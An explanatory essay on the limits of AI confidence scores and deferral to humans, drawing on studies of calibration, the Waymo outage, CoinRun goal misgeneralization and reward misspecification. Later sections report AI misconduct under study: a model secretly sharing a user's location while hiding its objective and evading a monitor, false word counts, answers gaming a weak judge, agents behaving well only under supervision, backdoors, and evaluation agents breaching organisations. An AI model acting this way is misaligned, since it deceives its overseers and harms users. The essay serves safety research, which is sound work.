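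*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared people who saw an AI system's confidence next to its suggestions with people who saw only the suggestions. Displaying the confidence reduced over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) but increased under-reliance (rejecting its advice when it is right). It did not directly improve people's performance on the task or make their reliance more appropriate overall.

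A safety engineer might welcome this result where people can refer doubtful cases to a specialist, since a needless second look does less harm than an accepted error. But people in the experiment had no specialist to consult, so anyone who departed from a correct suggestion gave a wrong answer, which is as bad as following a wrong suggestion. A display that makes people more sceptical of everything would help more in a hospital where scepticism leads to another test than in one where it leads to a different diagnosis.

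People who misjudged how often they were right were more likely to rely on the system inappropriately, whether or not the system's confidence was accurate. For example, a doctor who is wrongly sure of a diagnosis can dismiss a well-calibrated warning. Better confidence scores would not fix this, although training doctors to judge their own accuracy might.

Another set of experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), deliberately gave some participants overconfident scores and others underconfident ones. Among participants who were not told about the miscalibration, average trust in the scores was almost the same for the overconfident system (4.92) and the underconfident one (4.91). Most of those who were told about it could recognise it, and their average trust was lower, at 4.18 for the overconfident system and 4.26 for the underconfident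 one.

A safety engineer would want people to trust the overconfident system less, as they did. But telling people that the underconfident system was right more often than its scores implied also lowered their trust in its predictions, from 4.99 to 4.42, and in its overall capability. People seem to have taken a fault in the score as a sign of a fault in the system. A hospital that warned its staff about a badly calibrated score might therefore lead them to reject good answers.

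In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2024) write that interface design, data display and user training can make a big difference to how useful uncertainty estimates are. A doctor can learn more from a well-calibrated probability than from a flag. Software that reads eye scans would classify both a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease and one with a 30% chance as "probably healthy", but a doctor would probably order further tests only for the second.

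They also warn that uncertainty estimates can create a false sense of confidence. They want designers to plan for confident errors, because a model may give a high score to an input beyond anything its developers tested. Operators therefore can't relax completely when the model doesn't flag an input. If the radiologist used to check every scan and now checks only the ones the software flags, confident errors get less scrutiny than they did before the hospital used confidence scores.

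### Which patients benefit

Abstaining on low-confidence inputs can leave some people worse served. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that it can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and calls this failure insidious because average accuracy generally improves. The effect depends on how confident the model's right and wrong answers are within each group.

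An invented example shows how this can happen. A hospital has 1,000 patients, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one.

| | Large group | Small group | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with no abstention | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Cases referred | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Errors among them | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Errors that remain | 30 of 810 (3.7%) | 28 of 90 (31.1%) | 58 of 900 (6.4%) |

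The model refers the same share of each group to the radiologist, and the overall error rate nearly halves. But the model gives high confidence to its wrong answers about the small group, so almost all of the errors it refers come from the large group. Before referral was introduced, a patient from the small group was three times as likely as one from the large group to receive a wrong answer. That patient is now more than eight times as likely to receive one, and the hospital will not notice the change unless it counts errors by group.

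Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, treat such gaps as a question of safety reserves. They suggest limiting the ratio of a protected group's risk of harm to everyone else's, for example to 5 to 4. The invented hospital exceeded that limit before it used a threshold and exceeded it by more afterwards.

Abstention did work well on models that were equally accurate for each group before abstaining, although such models are hard to train. Setting different thresholds for each group would not help the small group much in this example, because the model assigns similar confidence to its right and wrong answers for that group. A model can also assign low confidence to nearly everyone in the small group. They then avoid its errors but wait longer for a diagnosis, so it matters how delays, as well as errors, are distributed between groups.

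### When nobody has time to look

All of these calculations assume there is time for a review, a condition that Varshney and Alemzadeh add to Varshney's earlier account. Manual examination suits applications that allow enough time for it. When a system must act within milliseconds, it can only use options like a dead man's switch, which stop the operation in a reasonable manner.

A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second. If a remote helper needs ten seconds to understand a camera image, the car will have travelled about 140 metres before the helper can answer. The car therefore needs an onboard fallback.

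A flagged input can go to another automated system. Gu and Easwaran suggest a traditional controller, designed without machine learning. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, study a fast model that answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the input to a slower, more accurate one. This arrangement answers easy inputs quickly and doesn't need a person on call. The two models may share their first few layers to save time, but if those layers lose the detail that distinguishes an unfamiliar object, neither model can recover it.

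Park and colleagues also consider a robot that moves only while its confidence that the next action is safe stays above a threshold. To give that confidence a guarantee, they group held-out examples by score, count the correct answers in each group, and calculate a range that very probably contains the group's true accuracy. For a single group of 100 examples with no errors, a standard 95% range runs from 96.4% to 100%. A cautious designer would use the lower figure, because the perfect result may have been partly luck.

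As with conformal prediction, the guarantee no longer holds if the inputs change, which Park and colleagues acknowledge. A robot would stop when it should in a building like the one in its test data, but if its training data never included glass walls, the same procedure could report a high lower bound for an action that drives the robot into one.

Stopping is also not always safe. A dead man's switch works on a train because a stopped train is usually in less danger than one without a driver, and the signals behind it hold back other trains. A car that stops in the middle of a junction has no such protection, and it may block other people.

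### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, described the outage in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a "confirmation check" to a person before proceeding. Waymo doesn't say whether a confidence score triggers these requests, but they serve the same purpose as abstention, since the car hands over a decision it could have made itself.

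The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed replies and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, and that the requests multiplied as it continued into the evening.

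City officials later gave figures for the delays. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), instead reports more than 1,500 stalled *robotaxis*. Wang's count of stops seems more likely to be right, because one car can stop several times and 1,500 cars would be more than half of Waymo's fleet, which totals just over 2,500 across all its regions according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

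SFCTA reports that people also had to retrieve at least 63 of the stopped cars by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes.

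Each request was reasonable on its own, but too many cars requested help at once. A car that is uncertain whether it may enter a junction requests help from a person, and on an ordinary day the answer comes quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and that 20 helpers each need half a minute per request. The helpers can answer 40 requests a minute and receive about 17. If an outage makes each car request help every ten minutes, they receive 100 a minute, and the backlog at first grows by 60 cars a minute. A car that joins the queue behind 300 others waits seven and a half minutes.

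This breaks an assumption in the formula $n \times r \times a$, which treats $a$ as fixed. Here, the share of flags that somebody handles in time falls as the number of flags rises. A distribution shift that affects every car at once therefore increases requests for help just when each request is least likely to get a timely answer. Chow's rule has a similar problem, since it treats each input separately. Asking causes little disruption when help takes seconds, but a long queue leaves a stopped car blocking the road for many minutes, so the car should ask less often when the queue is long.

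Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the helpers and the software treat each car independently. A car's confidence in its own next move would not have shown which cars needed to move first.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the outage an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in the Cyprus Mail report that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both blame the fallback. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. Outsiders would need that ratio to estimate how large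 a surge the fallback could handle.

More helpers would have shortened the queue, but a company can't keep enough staff on duty for a day when every car calls at once. Waymo's main remedy was to make cars need help less often. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told the hearing that cars at dark traffic lights then don't need remote assistance. In terms of Chow's rule, the extra information raises the chance that the car's own decision is right. This should work for the next power cut, but Koopman was more concerned about an earthquake and argued that regulators should demand some proof that the cars will handle one properly.

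### Acting sensibly while unsure

Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the natural response to an unfamiliar input is to ask a person, but that even when there is time to ask, it may be unclear what to ask if the output is complex. For example, if a model translates a 30-page contract and reports 60% confidence, the reviewer doesn't know which clause to check. The paper points to early work on identifying which parts of an output a model is uncertain about.

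For time-critical cases, Amodei and colleagues suggest reachability analysis, which lets a system pursue its goal only while a cautious policy can still bring it to safety. For example, a robot helicopter may dive as long as it can still pull out. If it then meets an unfamiliar situation, it still has room to recover and doesn't need an instant answer from anyone. They knew of no work that had combined such methods with the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

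Room to recover can also give people time to intervene. Discussing safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues note that a quadcopter far above the ground leaves ample time for a person or another policy to rescue it. A car could gain some time by slowing down as soon as it becomes unsure, before it reaches the junction. Amodei and colleagues also raise the problem of finding safe actions to take while waiting for an answer. A robotaxi can abstain by stopping at the kerb or in the traffic lane, but stopping in the lane could block an ambulance.

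An agent may also be able to resolve its own uncertainty. It could move closer to a speaker it can't hear, try a possibly dangerous chemical reaction on a small scale in a controlled setting, or practise on accented speech before anyone relies on its transcriptions. Amodei and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning systems of the time did little of this, perhaps because the usual test environments were too simple to reward it. Waymo's outage messages are a modest example of the same idea, since one fact from outside the car lets it treat a puzzling junction as an ordinary four-way stop.

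These responses reduce the dependence on human reviewers, but each requires some knowledge of the hazard. The safety of a cautious policy depends on how well engineers understand what can go wrong, and gathering information helps only if the agent can tell which information it lacks. Engineers can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground because they know that the ground is the danger, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such danger for an agent that runs a power grid.

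In 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with floods both when they drove on and when they stopped. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In San Francisco that November, cars stopped at the water instead, and some blocked junctions. Waymo suspended service in the city until the roads and the forecast improved.

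## Misuse, wrong goals and other failures that low confidence does not signal

The cars that stopped at San Francisco's floodwater had at least detected a problem. A confidence score helps only when a model makes a mistake that it could in principle flag as doubtful. A failure falls within the argument's scope if a perfect estimate of the chance that the model's answer was right would have been low.

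A confidence estimate depends on what "right" means. A diagnosis is right if the patient has the disease. An agent's action might count as right if it does what the user asked, earns the reward the agent was trained on, or does what the developer intended. A perfect estimate of the probability of one of these can be high while the probability of another is close to zero.

### Correct answers to harmful requests

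Suppose someone asks an assistant for an email that imitates a bank and persuades customers to hand over their passwords. The assistant has learned from thousands of bank emails and writes a convincing one. The email does what the user asked, so a perfect estimate of its accuracy would be high. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that misuse may begin with a system "working exactly as intended". A less accurate assistant would do less harm because its email would fool fewer people.

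Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, so they did not claim that confidence would prevent misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues do connect misuse with detecting unusual inputs. They argue that malicious users have an incentive to try new strategies, because familiar ones are far easier to identify and prevent. A detector that detects something unusual could switch the system to a safe policy and alert a person. They also warn that detection could be especially hard if malicious users use machine learning to evade the detector.

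Flagging unusual requests helps mainly with novel misuse. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, 80 of them in well-known ways. A detector flags the most unusual 1% of requests, including 16 of the 20 new attacks. It flags only about one of the 80 familiar attacks because they look like ordinary traffic. Reviewers then have to check 10,000 requests to find 17 attacks. To catch the other familiar attacks, the developer needs a filter trained on examples of known misuse to flag similar requests.

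Developers also train most language models to refuse dangerous requests. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, treats attacks on these refusals as another distribution shift, because the refusals protect people only if they extend to requests worded to evade them. On this view, the assistant makes two decisions about the bank email, whether to write it and what to write. A perfect estimate of whether it was right to comply would be low, even though the email is well written. A confidence score can therefore signal misuse only if developers score the decision to comply separately from the answer.

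### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also be good at pursuing the wrong goal. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing benign failures, in which an agent cannot cope with a new situation, from malign ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. Researchers call malign failures goal misgeneralization.

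The standard demonstration comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

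According to Plaut, such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. Its success rate after the coin moves is misleading, because an agent running to the right hits many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. A developer who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that the agent was seeking the coin and often failing.

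Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part that estimated how much reward was still to come. This estimate is similar to a confidence score because it predicts success. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

The actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

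A perfect estimate of the agent's chance of getting the coin would have dropped as the agent ran past it, so the argument covers this failure if "right" means what the designers intended. But the agent could not have learned such an estimate, because it faced the two-worlds problem from the theory of guarantees, applied to goals. Reaching the coin and reaching the wall were the same event in every training level, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which one mattered.

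Nor does the agent behave as though it were lost. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that an agent takes. In one, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. In the other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability if the agent mechanically follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, averaged over possible rules. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment together with, on average,

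$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They tested the definition on simulated paths across a grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path was goal-directed, whether it led to the right square or reliably to the wrong one. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 0.07. A monitor that looked for confused behaviour would therefore catch the wandering agent but miss the one with the wrong goal.

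Training can prevent this failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But developers who vary the coin's position must already suspect that position matters, so they need some other protection against differences that nobody thought of.

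### Agents that ask for help

Plaut proposes that agents learn to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations and ask for help. He argues that if a system behaved well in training and badly in deployment, the likely cause is a difference between the two. Many safety failures, including some that look like wrong goals, would then come from shifts that an agent could notice. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If it later finds a vase there, its training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The robot can't work out which by reasoning about its training data, but a person can tell it.

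*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. An agent trained on levels with the coin at the end played levels where the coin had been moved. A second agent, trained on levels like these, acted as the expert. At each step, the first agent could ask the expert to choose the action, and it did so when its uncertainty passed a threshold taken from its training runs. For example, it might ask whenever the probability of its favoured action was lower than in 80% of training steps.

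Asking for help based on any of the five measures of uncertainty about actions worked better than getting no help. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in its new position in the middle of the level. Moving the coin ruined the agent's performance but barely changed how often it was uncertain. A threshold set to trigger on 20% of training steps also triggered on about 20% of steps after the move, and other thresholds behaved similarly.

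Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, but no better than asking for help at random moments. Random requests clearly outperformed all five measures of action uncertainty, probably because they brought in the expert before the agent had passed the coin.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins, which no real developer could do for an unforeseen shift. The helper that saw the screen called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The helper that saw only the agent's internal representation called the expert less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps) than when it was not (13.4%), and tended to call near ledges. They conclude that the agent's internal state probably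 did not represent the coin. If so, no score computed from that state could have indicated that the coin had moved.

Plaut reports later CoinRun experiments in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level after the agent's first request for help. The two best methods were asking when the probability of the favoured action is low and asking with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The fixed-probability method works because levels that run long tend to be going badly. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, the agent has a 63% chance of having asked by step 100 and a 95% chance by step 300.

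The new rule may explain why low action probability did better than before. A mentor who takes over at the far wall can still go back for the coin, but help with a single action there achieves little. Plaut notes that running to the wall does no harm in this game and suggests testing a version where the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. Asking for help after that would be useless, as it would be for an agent that had already deleted a database.

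Asking for help also has theoretical support. Plaut and his collaborators proved that an agent can perform almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even when some errors are irreparable. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that it can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. These are demanding assumptions. In CoinRun, for example, two screens that differ only in the position of a small coin are nearly identical pixel by pixel but may require opposite actions.

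Language models may do better, because developers can tell them when to stop. Plaut describes an experiment with 12 models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses software tools. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A prompt that listed when the agent must quit, for example when it could not rule out negative consequences, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut acknowledges that no prompt in the experiment urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

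The more detailed prompt covers consequences, which is a broader question than whether the model is right. An agent can be certain that a command will delete a folder and still not know whether somebody needs it. Whether the agent has permission to act is a separate question. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Neither report shows how confident the agents were.

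Plaut grants several exceptions to his account. Some failures already happened in training, but developers either missed them because they were rare or decided to accept them. Agents that each behave safely on their own may cause harm together. Privacy problems also seem largely unrelated to distribution shift.

The hardest exception is an agent that behaves well only under supervision. Under Plaut's definition, the move from supervised to unsupervised operation is a distribution shift. But such an agent easily notices the shift, and noticing it triggers the bad behaviour. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. His proposal is meant to give an agent a reason to ask by having developers try to make it uncertain about its objective during training, not to catch an agent that already has the wrong objective and hides it.

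### A reward that was wrong from the start

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Designers can also choose the wrong reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on rewards that only approximated what the designers wanted. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast and left the merging car stuck.

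This behaviour earned a high reward in training, on familiar roads. Even a perfect estimate of the reward would therefore be high and give no warning, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would find none. As the researchers increased the size of the network, the agent suddenly switched from one strategy to the other, and journeys became much longer. Trends from smaller networks would not have predicted the switch.

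Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt therefore tried comparing each agent with a trusted one, usually a smaller model whose behaviour people had judged acceptable. At regular intervals, they took the situation the new agent was in and compared the probabilities that the two agents gave to each action. With $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ as these probabilities, one of their measures, the Hellinger distance, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

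Suppose two agents manage an epidemic by choosing whether to tighten restrictions. If the trusted agent would tighten them with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.9, the distance between them is 0.4. If their probabilities match, the distance is zero. Each run's score was either its average distance or its range, the gap between its largest and smallest distances. The table gives the chance that a problematic agent scored higher than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%.

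| Task and fault in the reward | Agents tested | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: aims wrongly weighted | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the junction | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed instead of journey time | 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: aims wrongly weighted | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic: political cost left out | 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

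A third detector, based on another distance, ranged from 88.9% on the bottleneck task to 45.2% on the epidemic task. Each of the three fell below 60% on at least one task, and a developer would not know in advance which to use. The percentages are also rough because there are so few agents in each row.

The comparison works even when the new agent is confident, which is its main advantage over a confidence score. However, it measures how much the agents differ, whether or not the difference is harmful. An agent that found a better way to merge would also differ from the trusted one, so somebody still has to decide whether the difference is an improvement.

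### Inputs chosen to mislead the score

If developers use such a detector during training to discourage bad behaviour, the agent may learn to evade detection instead of behaving well. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt warn that detectors used this way must be robust to being optimised against. Confidence scores need the same robustness when a person chooses the input.

A confidence score is a function of the input, $c(x)$, so whoever chooses $x$ also influences $c(x)$. Calibration offers little protection against an attacker, because it describes an average over a distribution of inputs. Suppose a model is right on 97% of the inputs to which it gives 97% confidence. An attacker who finds some of the other 3% and sends only those gets a wrong answer with 97% confidence every time.

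A perfect confidence estimate would flag deliberately misleading inputs, since the model's answers to them are wrong, so the argument covers deliberate deception. Real scores do much worse, as Hein and colleagues showed with noise images they had deliberately searched for. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that defences against misleading inputs were struggling to keep pace with attacks. They recommended testing models against kinds of attack that the defenders do not know beforehand, since real attackers are not limited to the small, invisible changes that much of the research had assumed.

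An attacker may also have tampered with the model before deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that works normally except that it lets anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery into a building. Tests on ordinary faces would show good accuracy and might show good calibration. The guarantees that Goldwasser and colleagues proved cover inputs chosen by an adversary, but only under strong assumptions and with a batch of test inputs.

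### What a model reports about itself

Researchers often use "confidence" for both a model's internal signals and its statements about itself, which can differ. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for conversation, the probability of the chosen answer was badly calibrated but still helped predict whether the answer was right, especially in more capable models. Such a model might state that it was certain while its probabilities indicated doubt. The gap could be wider in a model with a hidden goal, because the model may have information about what it is doing and give a false account of it.

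Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to close this gap with a small amount of training. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The training examples contained no secret goals.

They then gave the model, GPT-4.1, longer tasks with a hidden objective and instructions to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to arrange a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its replies with

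$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of admissions that were true and $R$ is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. The original model never admitted one, so it scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 on average, and it falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of the runs without one. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

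Asking the model directly about its hidden objectives revealed them, but a perfect estimate of its accuracy would not have, because the model usually carried them out successfully. The training did not significantly reduce how often the model completed the hidden objective or evaded a separate monitor, so its admissions are useful only if somebody asks for them and acts on the reply. The model was also less forthcoming when asked whether its behaviour had been harmful.

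The main limit is that the researchers had written each objective into the model's instructions, so the model could read and repeat it. A goal acquired by accident in training may not exist in any form that the model can report. For instance, if the CoinRun agent had no representation of the coin, it could not have reported that it was ignoring the coin.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for getting a model to report its own violations of instructions. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed each one. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and its content does not affect the reward for the main answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote false word counts after its sentences,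 then admitted in the confession that the sentences were not the requested lengths.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all answers, in which case the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. If the model broke its instructions in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22% of those violations.

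In another experiment, OpenAI rewarded both the main answers and the confessions using a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers became worse while appearing to improve, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI explains that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a false one that passes the judge. This may not hold for a model that can predict which false accounts the judge will accept. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says its experiments were small.

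Almost all of the missing confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore helps most with violations that the model can recognise, including some that it hides in its main answer, and least with the unrecognised errors that a confidence score was supposed to catch. The model also confesses only after it has answered, so an agent may have made a payment or deleted a file before anyone reads the confession.
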